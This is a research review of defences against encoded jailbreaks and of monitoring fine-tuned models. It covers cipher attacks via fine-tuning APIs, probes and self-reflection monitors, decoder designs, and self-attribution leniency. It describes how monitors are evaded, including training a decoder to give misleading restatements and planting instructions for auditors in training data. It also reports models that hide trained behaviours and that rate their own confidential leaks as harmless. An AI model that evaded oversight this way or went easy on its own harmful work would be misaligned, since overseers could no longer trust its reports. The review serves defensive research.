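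A company that uses one model as both assistant and checker can at least run the two roles in separate conversations. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested ten models in *Self-Attribution Bias*. They found that the models often judged an action more leniently when it appeared earlier in the conversation as their own work than when a user presented it in a new conversation. In one setting, seeing the code as its own earlier work made a model five times as likely to approve code it had written under the influence of a prompt injection.

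The bias also made the judgments less accurate. In a test of computer code, the chance that a model rated a working solution above a faulty one was 99% in a new conversation, 92% when it judged its own earlier message and 89% when it wrote and judged the code in the same message. Letting the model reason for longer did not reliably help. Telling it in a new conversation that it had written the code made little difference, so the problem seems to come from continuing the conversation, not from knowing who wrote the code. The bias matters most for evaluators that judge replies. Intention Analysis also uses a single conversation, but the model interprets the user's message before answering, a setup that Khullar and colleagues did not test.

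Using a different model for the second role seems an obvious way to reduce shared failure, but it may help less than one would expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models accept the same false claim. If the models wrongly accept false claims at rates *p₁* and *p₂*, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, the share of false claims that both accept is

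*p₁p₂* + *ρ*√(*p₁*(1 − *p₁*)*p₂*(1 − *p₂*))

The first term is the overlap from independent errors, and the second is the extra from correlated ones. If both models are wrong 10% of the time and the correlation is 0.36, they will both accept the same 4.2% of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this share to 3.3%. Halving one model's error rate, with the correlation still at 0.36, reduces it to 2.9%.

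Gorbett and colleagues measured those two correlations as averages over pairs from the same model family and pairs from different families. They used 15 open models and read the judgments from the models' internal activations with small classifiers called probes. Shared errors fell from 9.8% within families to 8.9% across them with one type of probe, but rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. The rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a company would do better to measure a particular pair's errors than to assume that models from different developers will fail differently.

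The claims were factual statements, not harmful requests, so the rates may not apply to guards. Other work suggests that overlapping errors will be a bigger problem with stronger models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more correlated errors among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

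### Which mistakes a second role can correct

Using the assistant model as a checker too adds the most protection when the model understands a request but the attack stops that understanding from affecting its answer. Role-play jailbreaks are the clearest example. In these cases, the checker should work in a new conversation and read the reply as well as the input, because the reply may contain plain evidence of harm. Some defences infer the request from the reply alone.

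Using the same model as a checker helps much less when the assistant's mistake is misreading the message. If the model takes a ciphered request for a harmless puzzle when it answers, it will probably do the same when it checks, though this is dangerous only if it later works out the real request. Injected instructions can also affect both roles, since both have to read the attacker's text. The effect of altering the model's weights is less predictable. *Behind Harmful Compliance* (2026) reports that some models altered to answer harmful requests still labelled those requests as harmful, while others had largely lost that ability.

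## Fine-tuned models asked to judge ciphers only they can read

Several AI companies sell fine-tuning as a service, so an outsider can alter a commercial model's weights without breaking into anything. A customer uploads example conversations, and the company trains a copy of its model on them for the customer to use. Most customers want a particular style or better answers in a specialist field, but a customer can also teach the copy a private cipher, then use the cipher to send harmful requests and receive harmful answers that the company's filters can't read.

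The company still runs the model, so it can inspect the training data and every message, but it can't read the cipher. The obvious candidate to decode it is the model that the customer has just trained. In practice, this resembles the shared-key variant of Ball and colleagues' theorem, in which only the model working with the attacker can read the message.

### GPT-4 as a judge of its own encoded answers

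Halawi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Covert Malicious Finetuning*, tried this on GPT-4 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, as part of the company's programme for outside testers. Their fine-tuned copy refused all 520 harmful requests in a public test set when they were in plain English, but answered 99.4% of them when they were in cipher. Ordinary GPT-4 flagged 4.2% of the encoded answers as harmful, while the fine-tuned copy flagged 99.2%. Training the copy to give harmful answers had not removed its ability to recognise them.

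A checker that flagged everything would do even better on this test, so Halawi and colleagues ran another. They used encoded answers from an earlier version of the copy, which knew the cipher but gave harmful answers to only about a quarter of the requests. The fine-tuned copy's verdicts on the encoded text agreed with ordinary GPT-4's verdicts on the decoded text 95% of the time. The description doesn't make clear whether this test included all of the earlier version's answers. If it did, a checker that flagged everything would have agreed with GPT-4 only about a quarter of the time, so the copy must have been reading the cipher.

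The copy only had to label the answers, not translate them for a separate guard, but a model that can judge enciphered messages this well can probably translate them too.

Halawi and colleagues warn against relying on this defence because it requires trusting a "potentially compromised system". A customer who teaches a model a cipher could also train it to refuse any safety check. The model they tested had no such training, so the 99.2% figure applies only to a customer who hasn't tried to defeat the check.

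### Four monitors and seven ciphers

*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (Youstra, Mahfoud and colleagues, 2025) compared this kind of self-check with three alternatives. Its benchmark, CIFR, uses copies of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Smaller models reasoned too poorly in cipher for the attacks to work.

Some of the copies learned harmless tasks, such as following instructions, answering questions about proteins or imitating a stronger model. Seven others each learned a cipher and how to answer harmful requests in it. Five of the ciphers turn a message into obvious gibberish or strings of numbers, and two hide it in lines that look like ordinary verse. The researchers also tried two ciphers that were more secure, but dropped them because the model couldn't write harmful answers in them.

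The researchers tested four monitors. The first was OpenAI's moderation service, a small classifier that scores text for harmful content. The second was a 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, which the customer had not trained and which judged both the message and the reply. The third was self-reflection, in which the fine-tuned model wrote an analysis of the message and its own potential reply, then gave a verdict. The fourth was a probe that read the fine-tuned model's activations in one of its middle layers at the end of the message.

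The probe's training included four of the ciphers. The other three tested whether it could handle new ones. Two were new examples of familiar types, and one was a new type. The table gives the share of encoded harmful requests that each monitor flagged.

| Cipher | Moderation service | Claude Sonnet | Self-reflection | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number codes | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
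| Scrambled alphabet A | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 |
| Scrambled alphabet B | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Verse A | 0.000 | 0.458 | 0.874 | 1.000 |
| Scrambled alphabet C (new to the probe) | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.968 |
| Verse B (new to the probe) | 0.002 | 0.807 | 0.885 | 0.993 |
| Letter grid (new type for the probe) | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.995 |

Youstra and colleagues report that probes detect over 99% of the attacks, which is true on average but not for every cipher. Self-reflection averaged 96% and Claude Sonnet 90%.

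Even if we accept the scores as reported, self-reflection missed about one in eight requests written in the first verse cipher, so an attacker who kept trying would soon get a request through.

### Noticing a cipher without reading it

Claude and the fine-tuned model both had instructions to treat encrypted messages as unsafe. Claude's instructions included an encoded message as an example of unsafe content and a rule to mark anything doubtful as unsafe. A monitor could therefore score perfectly on the five obvious ciphers by noticing that the text was not normal language, without understanding it.

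Claude probably did this for at least some of them, since nobody had taught it the ciphers. In 2024, ordinary GPT-4 flagged only 4.2% of the encoded answers when asked to judge whether each one complied with a harmful request. Claude is a different model, but the change in instructions probably explains much of the difference.

On the same five ciphers, self-reflection scored between 0.997 and 0.999, slightly below Claude. The fine-tuned model's one advantage, its ability to read the cipher, made no visible difference to the scores, so a company that only wants to block obvious ciphertext does not need the compromised model.

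The verse ciphers are a better test, because the text looks innocent to a reader who doesn't know the trick. Self-reflection flagged 87% of requests in the first cipher and 89% in the second, compared with 46% and 81% for Claude. Knowing the cipher probably helped, but the fine-tuned model may also have learned to associate odd verse with secret messages without working out what each message meant. A guard that relies on self-decoding would need the written analyses to state the hidden requests, but the scores count only the final verdicts, so they don't show whether the analyses did this.

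Every encoded message in the benchmark was harmful, because Youstra and colleagues deliberately left harmless use of the cipher-trained copies undefined. A program that flagged all ciphertext would therefore have scored 1.000 on every row of the table.

The monitors did not flag everything. On the copies with harmless training, Claude and self-reflection each gave the right verdict at least 97% of the time on six of seven tasks, including the technical questions about proteins. On the seventh, a set of general questions, Claude was right 83% of the time and self-reflection 86%. But none of these tasks involved ciphers, so the results don't show how often a monitor would block a harmless message written in cipher.

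How much this matters depends on what customers do. Few have an honest reason to teach a model a private cipher, so a company could reasonably ban the practice. A ban would be easy to enforce on ciphers that look like gibberish but not on ciphers that look like verse, because the company would have to block a lot of ordinary poetry too. For verse ciphers, a monitor has to tell harmful messages from harmless ones, which CIFR did not test. A better test would send both kinds of message in the same cipher and count how many of each the monitor flags. Halawi and colleagues' agreement test comes closest to this design.

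### What the probe may have learned

A probe is attractive here because it doesn't depend on what the model writes. A customer who trained the model to give reassuring verdicts would not necessarily change the activations the probe reads. But high scores on CIFR don't establish that the probe detects harm in ciphertext.

According to Youstra and colleagues, the harmful training examples came from the cipher-trained copies and the harmless ones from the copies with harmless training. A probe could separate these two groups by learning to recognise ciphertext, or even by learning which type of copy it was reading. Theirs seems to have learned more than that, because it was right at least 99.6% of the time on the copies with harmless training, where the tests appear to include harmful requests in plain English. But a probe that had learned to flag both harmful English and all ciphertext would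 get the same results.

Two further experiments leave this question open. When the researchers trained the probe only on plain text, it did poorly on new ciphers. Adding one type of cipher to its training improved it greatly, and adding more types helped further. The researchers conclude that the probe learns to recognize harm independently of the encryption. But a probe learning to spot ciphertext would also improve sharply after its first examples.

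In the other experiment, Youstra and colleagues trained a probe, removed the activation direction it relied on, and trained another on what was left. Each of the first 100 probes separated the two groups perfectly. The researchers infer that the model represents harm in many independent ways. It's also possible that the groups were easy to separate because ciphertext and plain text differ in so many ways.

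To test whether these directions affected behaviour, the researchers pushed the model's activations along them while it answered a request for help with hacking. Strong pushes made it comply, while similar pushes barely changed its answer to a harmless security question. But in their examples, pushing strongly either way along the first direction weakened the refusal. If the direction simply measured harm, pushing one way should have made the model more cautious. The refusals may have failed because any large disturbance disrupts them.

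Youstra and colleagues acknowledge not testing the probe against adaptive attacks. This is a serious gap because the customer chooses the training data and could look for data that changes the activations as well as the answers. The probe may well be the best of the four monitors, but its scores come from customers who weren't trying to evade it.

### Training a decoder to mislead its guard

A customer could try to defeat self-decoding by training the model to give a harmless-sounding restatement whenever it sees the private cipher. The model would then be colluding, because it would be helping harmful content get past its checker, but it would not need a motive. It would only have learned to give a particular response to a particular input, as it did when it learned the cipher.

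The damage would be easy to miss because the decoder could remain faithful on Base64, Arabizi and every other format the company tested. The chance of a faithful decoding, *d*, would fall to nearly zero only for the customer's own cipher. The guard's catch rate on that cipher would then be close to *g₀*, its hit rate on unfaithful decodings, which was 5% in the earlier example. Neither cipher study trained its models to decode unfaithfully, so neither measured how well this would work.

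Training can also make a model less likely to report a behaviour without removing the behaviour. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring a particular country. Many versions readily described their behaviour when asked. The researchers then trained them on example answers that did not reveal it. The models still showed the behaviour but became much less likely to admit it, even when asked questions that were not in the training.

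An AI investigator that could chat freely with these models and make ten guesses identified the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of attempts, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. The models were concealing general habits rather than the meaning of a specific message, so these rates don't apply to decoding. But there is no obvious reason why training a model to misreport one cipher would be harder than training it to conceal a general habit.

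A company can try to reverse such training. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) developed a small set of extra weights that makes a fine-tuned model describe what it has learned. They trained the weights on hundreds of models with known behaviours, none involving ciphers. They then attached the weights to nine models that had learned to answer harmful requests in cipher, asked each about its behaviour, and used another model to condense the answers into five guesses.

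At least one of the guesses was right 57.8% of the time. In five attempts per model, the method caught seven of the nine models at least once. The correct guesses described a willingness to answer harmful requests but never mentioned the cipher. A company can therefore use the method to flag a customer's model, but it doesn't help a guard read a particular message.

The method also has a high false positive rate. When a model lacks the behaviours that the adapter learned to report, the adapter tends to make the model report them anyway. The 57.8% is hard to use without a false positive rate for harmless fine-tuned models, because a company can't tell how many honest customers it would accuse.

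Shenoy and colleagues didn't train the nine cipher models to resist questioning, but they tested the adapter on the AuditBench models, which had such training. An investigator with the adapter succeeded in 59% of attempts, about the same rate as the best tool in the original AuditBench tests. Training a model to resist questioning evidently doesn't erase the information, at least for these behaviours.

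*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) describes a method that uses a model's knowledge of the cipher without asking it what a message means. The method looks for a plain-language instruction that makes the model as likely as possible to produce the customer's encoded training examples.

1. The method puts a block of adjustable numbers where the model's instructions would normally go, and tunes the numbers until the model predicts the encoded examples well.
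2. It asks the model to put these numbers into words.
3. It builds up the wording a sentence at a time, keeping the versions that best predict the examples when they are used as instructions.

Hu and colleagues tried this on four ciphers and two open models, running each combination four times. The models knew the ciphers but had not yet learned to answer harmful requests in them. In every combination, at least one run produced text that mentioned harmful topics or contained explicitly harmful instructions. When the researchers repeated the search with models that had not learned the ciphers, the text was generic in all but one case, so the harmful content must have come mostly from the models' knowledge of the ciphers.

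With one of the models, Google's Gemma-4-31B, the text was often a statement about refusing harmful requests, from which a company could still infer that something is wrong. The method reveals what training data is about but can't decode a single message. It may be harder to mislead than direct questioning, since the score depends on how well the wording predicts the data. But the model still proposes the wording, and Hu and colleagues did not test models trained to keep it bland.

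### A decoder the customer hasn't touched

The strongest reason to use the compromised model is that no other model can read the cipher. This was more true in 2024, when Halawi and colleagues found that ordinary GPT-4 couldn't decode either of their two ciphers, a scrambled alphabet and a verse cipher, even with 25 examples.

A year later, *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) gave Claude Sonnet 4 the customer's training data and access to the model before and after fine-tuning. Claude learned both ciphers from the data, then wrote harmful questions in cipher, sent them to the fine-tuned model and decoded the replies. The suspect model only has to answer as it would answer the customer, and an unaltered model reads the replies, so the method doesn't rely on the suspect model's opinion.

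The auditor worked well on only some attacks. Across eight types of malicious fine-tuning, only two of which used ciphers, it caught 56.2% of cases at a threshold where it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless ones. It had more trouble with the verse cipher than with the scrambled alphabet. An unaltered model can also refuse to help. Egler and colleagues used Sonnet because safeguards made Opus 4, Anthropic's larger model, decline to work with openly ciphered content.

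These ciphers are also weak. About 100 characters of text are enough to break a scrambled alphabet. A customer could choose a stronger cipher, but only one that the target model can learn. Youstra and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B could not learn the two more secure ciphers they tested, but they expect future models to learn increasingly sophisticated ones. Newer auditors should be better at reading ciphers too, so it isn't clear which side will benefit more.

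Giving an auditor the training data also gives the customer a way to attack the auditor. The customer could include instructions in the data to ignore any signs of harm. Egler and colleagues tried to distract the auditor and failed, but they think a more sophisticated attacker might succeed. Even so, a company that holds the customer's training data should probably try an unaltered model first, because the customer can try to trick that model through the data but can't change its weights.

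### Leniency toward a model's own work

A model might also collude without an attacker training it to. It would have to recognise that an honest report would get some content blocked, prefer that the content get through, and change its report for that reason. The cipher studies found no sign of this. In Halawi and colleagues' test, the fine-tuned GPT-4 flagged nearly all of its own harmful answers.

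The closest evidence is Khullar and colleagues' finding that models were more lenient when they judged their own earlier actions. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated real leaks of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk when it judged them in a new conversation, but 0 when the same leak appeared as its own earlier action. Reversals toward leniency were five to ten times as common as reversals toward strictness.

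The leniency was strongest when the model had produced the work itself, and often much weaker when the researchers put another model's code in the same place in the conversation. Companies can easily miss the problem because they often test their checkers on a fixed set of examples from other sources. When Claude Sonnet 4 judged code written by GPT-5, for example, it had a 99% chance of rating a working solution above a faulty one, even in the format that produced leniency. GPT-5 was less accurate when it judged its own code in that format.

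Khullar and colleagues call this an "existence proof of collusion-like failures in non-scheming AIs". The effect resembles collusion because a model approves its own harmful action. But a model trying to protect itself should be lenient whenever it knows that the work is its own, and telling a model this in a new conversation made little difference. Khullar and colleagues conclude that leniency is not decisive evidence of scheming, since models that aren't scheming can also be lenient.

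According to *Breaking the Mirror* (2025), earlier work found that leading models recognise their own outputs and favour them over those of other models, and that fine-tuning can strengthen both tendencies. If so, a private cipher could increase this bias, since it would unmistakably identify who wrote a message.

However, much of this apparent favouritism may come from ordinary uncertainty. A model that gets a hard question wrong may also be bad at judging answers to it, and will sometimes pick its own wrong answer by chance. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, corrected for this by measuring how often the judge also favoured another model's wrong answer to the same question.

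After the correction, about half of the results across the four earlier studies that Roytburg and colleagues repeated were no longer statistically significant. On a reading test, Llama-3.1-8B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 33.5% of being the better choice. That was 7.6 percentage points lower than the probability it gave to other models' wrong answers, so the figure wasn't evidence of favouritism. But on a test of general instructions, Gemma-2-9B still favoured its own worse answers by 22.9 points after the correction.

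This criticism mostly doesn't apply to Khullar and colleagues' results, because they compared a model's ratings of the same action in two formats. The task was equally difficult both times, so difficulty can't explain the change in ratings. Their leniency effect is therefore the stronger evidence, though they tested mostly short, simple tasks and don't know how large the effect would be in long, realistic ones.

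None of these studies tested whether a model would soften a restatement on its own initiative to get a request past a guard. The models were judging their own work, whereas a decoder restates a message that someone else wrote. A model that is too lenient with its own code might still report a user's request accurately.

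## Decoders that see less of the attacker's text

A company that doesn't trust its target model to decode can use a different decoder, limit how much of the attacker's text the decoder reads, or do both. Using a different decoder prevents a customer's fine-tuning of the target model from affecting the decoding, but the decoder can still follow instructions hidden in a message. Withholding the message from the decoder prevents that, but may also withhold the information needed to understand the code.

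### Ordinary programs for known encodings

DecipherGuard, which researchers developed with the toll-road company Transurban, does most of its decoding without a language model. It handles each message in four steps:

1. A standard program tries to decode the message as Base64. If this works, the result goes straight to the guard.
2. Otherwise, a language detector checks whether the message is in Zulu. If it is, a translation service turns it into English.
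3. If the message isn't in Zulu, another program tries to undo a Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. It tries each shift until the language detector reports English. Plain English passes unchanged, at a shift of zero.
4. A fine-tuned version of Llama Guard 3 labels the result safe or unsafe.

*DecipherGuard* tested this on 1,879 harmful prompts, each disguised by ten attacks. Three attacks used the encodings above, five used templates such as role-play, and two hid the request in code. The table gives the share of prompts that each guard blocked.

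| Attack | Unmodified Llama Guard 3 | DecipherGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Base64 | 3% | 99% |
| Caesar cipher | 5% | 85% |
| Zulu | 33% | 76% |
| All ten attacks | 58% | 94% |

Most of the gain came from fine-tuning. Decoding alone raised the share of prompts blocked from 58% to 76%, fine-tuning alone raised it to 92%, and the two together raised it to 94%. Each attack made up a tenth of the test, so even if the fine-tuned guard caught every prompt from the seven attacks that didn't use encoding, it must have caught at least 74% of the encoded prompts without decoding them.

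DecipherGuard may simply have learned that encoded text is unsafe. Its training included all three encodings, and every training example was a jailbreak labelled "unsafe". Its false positive rate was 1.1%, compared with 0.1% for the unmodified guard. But all 2,000 harmless test prompts were in plain English, so the test did not measure how often DecipherGuard would block an ordinary question in Zulu.

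The results for the unmodified guard are better evidence for the decoder. If decoding did not change detection of the other seven attacks, it raised detection of encoded prompts from an average of 13% to about 75%. The same guard caught 82% of the requests in plain text, so decoding restored most of the detection lost to encoding. But the study tested the decoder with only one guard, and in the recover-and-reguard experiments decoding helped some guards and hurt others.

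An attacker can't give instructions to the Base64 and Caesar programs, but it's less certain that the same is true of the translation step. The prototype used googletrans, a software library that sends text to Google's translation service. Users hijacked the Gemini-based version of that service in 2026, but nothing indicates that the tests used that version. The researchers recommend replacing googletrans with a translation model on the company's own computers, mainly to keep customers' messages private.

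The main weakness is limited coverage. The language detector recognises 75 languages, but the system translates only Zulu. It also stops after one successful decoding, so a Zulu message wrapped in Base64 reaches the guard still in Zulu. A mostly English message with a short encoded passage would probably count as English and pass unchanged.

Many other disguises have no matching step. In *Unread or Unenforced*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard on 19 ways of disguising text, including look-alike letters, reordered words and invisible characters between letters. On the genuine ciphers in the set, neither guard blocked more than 2 of 100 harmful requests.

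Developers can add more decoding programs. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) describes a filter that decodes seven formats, including Base64, hexadecimal and the codes that web pages use for special characters. The filter also replaces look-alike letters and reverses Leetspeak before searching for suspicious phrases. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026), a study of attacks on AI payment agents, proposes handling nested encodings by running the decoders repeatedly until the text stops changing and scanning every intermediate version. The study did not test this.

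None of these programs can help when an attacker invents a private vocabulary and explains it only in the prompt.

### Decoding a reply without the prompt

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are guards trained on examples that language models generate from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. When Anthropic tested them, its researchers had to grade the target model's reply to find out whether a jailbreak had worked, and that reply might be in a cipher, another language or a code defined in the attacker's prompt.

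*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) divides the decoding between two calls to a language model. The first call receives the prompt but not the reply. It writes instructions for decoding any reply the prompt might produce, and predicts whether the reply will need decoding. The second call receives those instructions and the reply, but not the prompt, and rewrites the reply in plain English. Further calls then compare the result with a list of facts that a harmful answer would contain.

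Suppose a user tells a model to call eggs "moons" and boiling "singing", then asks for a recipe. The model replies, "Sing the moon for eight minutes." The decoder's first call reads the prompt and writes a two-word glossary. The second call uses the glossary to translate the reply into "Boil the egg for eight minutes", without reading the user's message.

Strict rules limit what the first call's instructions may contain. Sharma and colleagues give reasons for only a few of them, but the errors the rules prevent are fairly clear from how the grading works.

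| Rule for the decoding instructions | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| Cover only how to decode the reply, not what it says | Material from the prompt ends up in the decoded reply |
| List every substitution the prompt defines | The second call has to guess at a code it has no key for |
| Use only steps a model can do without tools | The second call invents the output of a program it can't run |
| Don't add, remove, correct or change information | A useless answer gains harmful facts, or a harmful one loses them |
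| Don't summarise, expand or set a length | The decoder drops details that the graders count, or pads the reply with new ones |
| Don't ask the decoder to verify the content | The decoder repairs a wrong answer, and a failed jailbreak looks successful |
| Don't say what the decoded text should contain | The decoder writes the expected answer from its own knowledge |
| Don't ask the decoder to answer questions or do tasks | The user's request passes through the instructions, and the decoder carries it out |
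| Keep technical terms | Simpler wording hides the specific facts that the graders look for |

The second call must decode the whole reply and keep any mistakes. It must not change the content even if the decoding instructions tell it to, which gives some protection if the first call has gone wrong. It must also leave plain English unchanged, because the first call writes its instructions without knowing whether the target model used the code. A target that was told to write backwards may have refused in normal English, and reversing that refusal would turn it into gibberish.

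The second call is only partly isolated from the attacker. The first call reads the whole prompt, so an injection could affect the instructions it writes. The attacker could also ask the target model to include commands in its reply. Still, a command in the prompt reaches the model that writes the plain text only if the first call carries it over into the decoding instructions. That should make an attack harder, but Sharma and colleagues report neither attacks on the decoding step nor a measure of its accuracy.

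Anthropic used this method for grading, not as a live filter. The live system had one classifier for prompts and another that scored the reply token by token, so it could stop a harmful answer partway through. The grading decoder worked on finished replies, so a live version would have to delay each reply while a model rewrote all of it.

The outside testers who attacked the system also had different incentives from someone trying to get past a live guard, who wants it to find no harmful content. Anthropic paid the testers up to $15,000 for a successful jailbreak, so they gained when the graders found harmful content. The most successful testers mostly exploited the grading, either by asking innocent-sounding versions of the questions or by getting very long replies that happened to match more of the expected facts. Their attempts therefore provide little evidence about whether someone could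 make the decoder hide harmful content.

### Guessing the request from the reply

A decoder can also do without the prompt entirely. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation*, reasoned that an attacker writes the prompt but only influences the reply, and that a harmful reply usually gives away what the user asked for. Their method works as follows:

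1. The target model answers the message, and the system holds the reply back. If the reply is a refusal, the user gets a standard refusal.
2. Otherwise, a second model reads only the reply and guesses the request behind it. If several requests would fit, it gives the most harmful one.
3. The system checks the guess by measuring how likely the target model would be to write the first 150 tokens of the reply in response to it. If the fit is poor, the user gets the original reply.
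4. If the fit is good, the target model answers the guessed request. If it refuses, the user gets a refusal. Otherwise, the user gets the original reply.

Vicuna-13B, a small open model, guessed the requests in the main tests. The targets were GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Vicuna itself, so the guesser was a separate model in all but the last case. Using GPT-3.5 or Llama 2 as the guesser instead made little difference to how well the defence protected Vicuna. The target model always made the final decision to refuse or answer the guessed request.

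The table shows how often PAIR, the prompt-revising attack, failed on 50 harmful requests. In the last column, PAIR could test its prompts against the defended system.

| Target model | No defence | Backtranslation | Backtranslation, with PAIR adapting to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36% | 88% | 76% |
| Llama 2 13B | 64% | 98% | 94% |
| Vicuna-13B | 8% | 94% | 56% |

Hiding the prompt from the guesser did not stop PAIR from adapting, especially against Vicuna, which has little safety training. The scoring was also lenient toward the defense, because an attack counted as successful only if a judge model gave the reply the maximum score for harm.

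The method worked fairly well on newer models. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared it with their own defence in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing*. Averaged over seven attacks, the method raised the share of attempts stopped from 31% to 86% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 12% to 75% for Mistral-7B. A simpler defence, in which the model judges its own reply, stopped 80% for Qwen but 94% for Mistral, so guessing the request isn't always worth the extra step.

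Mistral's results on plain harmful requests suggest that the guesses aren't always faithful. Mistral alone refused only 44% of one set, but with backtranslation the system stopped 91%. Some of the improvement came from giving the target a second chance to refuse. The rest may come from asking for the most harmful request that fits, which would tend to make the guess blunter than the original. Such exaggeration helps catch attacks but could also cause false positives.

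Wang, Bai and colleagues did not report a false positive rate, but they did score answers to 80 ordinary prompts for quality, and those scores would fall if the system refused too many. On a ten-point scale, the average score fell from 8.71 to 8.60 for GPT-3.5 and from 6.80 to 6.34 for Vicuna. Without the check in step 3, Vicuna's average fell to 6.11. The full method roughly doubled the time per ordinary request, from 42 to 87 seconds. The target usually refuses in its first few words, so the researchers also tried stopping its second answer after 20 tokens. This cut the time to 50 seconds with almost no loss of protection against one attack.

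Backtranslation is well suited to requests in cipher that get answers in plain English, because nothing has to decode the cipher, but it is badly suited to replies in cipher. Wang, Bai and colleagues acknowledge that their guessing model may be unable to handle cipher attacks, and they didn't test any.

The check in step 3 makes this weakness worse. The researchers added it to avoid refusing harmless requests after a bad guess, so the system releases a reply when the guess fits it badly. But if the guesser can't read an encoded reply, its guess will probably fit badly. Even a guess that fits may be something harmless, such as a request to write a coded message. Blocking replies that the guesser can't read would be safer, but it would also block people who use codes for honest reasons.

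### Rewriting with models outside the target

*SRD-Guard* (Wang, Wan and Wang, 2026) reads the whole message but leaves the decoding and judging to outside models. A rewriting model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash in its "thinking" mode, writes five more direct versions of the request. It is instructed to remove needless framing, such as a fictional setting, without adding new aims or softening harmful ones. Four small open models then score the original and each rewrite for risk from 0 to 10, and the system averages the four scores for each text.

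The system blocks the message if the original or any rewrite scores 6 or more, and passes it unchanged if all six score below 3. In all other cases, it compares the rewrites' average score with the original's score. If the average is higher, the target model receives the riskiest rewrite with a safety warning. Otherwise, it receives the original with a warning.

Wang, Wan and Wang tested SRD-Guard on 300 harmful requests under each of three attacks. The false positive column covers refusals on a set of 300 harmless but alarming prompts from OR-Bench-Hard.

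| Target model | UniAttack stopped | Cipher attack stopped | DeepInception stopped | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Uncensored | 91% | 85% | 98% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 100% | 100% | 100% | 12% |

The false positive rates are only about two percentage points above those of the undefended models. Intention Analysis, in which the target states the user's intent before answering, refused 46% and 38% of the same harmless prompts. It stopped more UniAttack prompts (98%) than SRD-Guard on the Llama model but fewer cipher attacks (68%).

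Without rewriting, SRD-Guard stopped only 63% of cipher attacks on the Llama model and 54% on DeepSeek. But the scores measure whether the whole system prevented a harmful answer, not whether the rewrites stated the hidden request correctly.

There are also reasons to doubt that the numbers would hold elsewhere. Adding a fifth scoring model cut the share of cipher attacks stopped from 85% to 66% and raised false positives from 8% to 32%, so the thresholds seem to suit one particular set of scorers. Wang, Wan and Wang chose four scorers and five rewrites partly because these settings did best in the same kind of test that produced the main results. Going from one rewrite to five also cut false positives from 24% to 8%, which is odd. The system blocks a message if any rewrite scores 6 or more, so extra rewrites should normally lead to more blocking.

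In half of the tests, the target is DeepSeek-V4-Flash and the rewriter appears to be the same model with longer reasoning, so the setup is close to self-decoding. The Llama tests are better evidence for an outside decoder, although the Llama target has had most of its safety training removed and refuses very little on its own.

None of the three attacks was designed to take control of the rewriter, so the results don't show how well SRD-Guard resists prompt injection. Using an outside model as the rewriter doesn't protect against injection, because it still reads all of the attacker's text. Five rewrites from one model may not help much either, since an instruction that affects one could affect all five. The scorers also read the original, which would expose an injection in plain English. But if the harmful part is in a cipher they can't read, they may score both the original and the innocent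 rewrites below 3, and the message would pass unchanged.

Sending the target a rewrite ensures that it answers something the scorers have read, but it also risks giving a weak target a plain version of a request that it couldn't have decoded. This may be why SemanticSmooth, a paraphrasing defence, raised the success rate of a cipher attack from 1% to 10% in tests by Zhang and colleagues.

### The trade-off between coverage and isolation

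The table compares the four designs. The costs and false positive rates come from different tests, so they don't show which design is best.

| Design | What the decoder reads | What it can miss | Extra work | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DecipherGuard | The whole message, mostly through programs that can't follow instructions | Any format without its own program | A few small programs and sometimes a translation; no timing reported | 1.1% on plain English; no test on harmless encoded text |
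| Anthropic's grading | First call: the prompt. Second call: the reply and the decoding instructions | Codes that the first call fails to explain | Two model calls, one of which rewrites the full reply | No separate figure for decoding |
| Backtranslation | Only the reply | Replies in code | A guess and a second answer; 20% to 109% more time | Only a small drop in answer quality reported |
| SRD-Guard | The whole message | Ciphers that the rewriter can't read | Five rewrites and 24 risk scores | 8% to 12% on alarming but harmless prompts |

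Anthropic's live guards provide the best evidence of what a decoder loses when it can't read the prompt. The first version judged replies in isolation, and attackers got past it by having the model use harmless words for dangerous things, such as "food flavorings" for chemicals. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* attributes part of the weakness to judging prompts and replies separately when the attack depends on the link between them. Backtranslation has the same weakness, since it would infer a harmless cooking request from a reply about food flavorings.

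In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two classifiers with an "exchange classifier" that reads the reply together with the prompt. Testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts against the old system and 2 in 226,000 against the new one, about half the rate. The new safeguards used 50% more compute.

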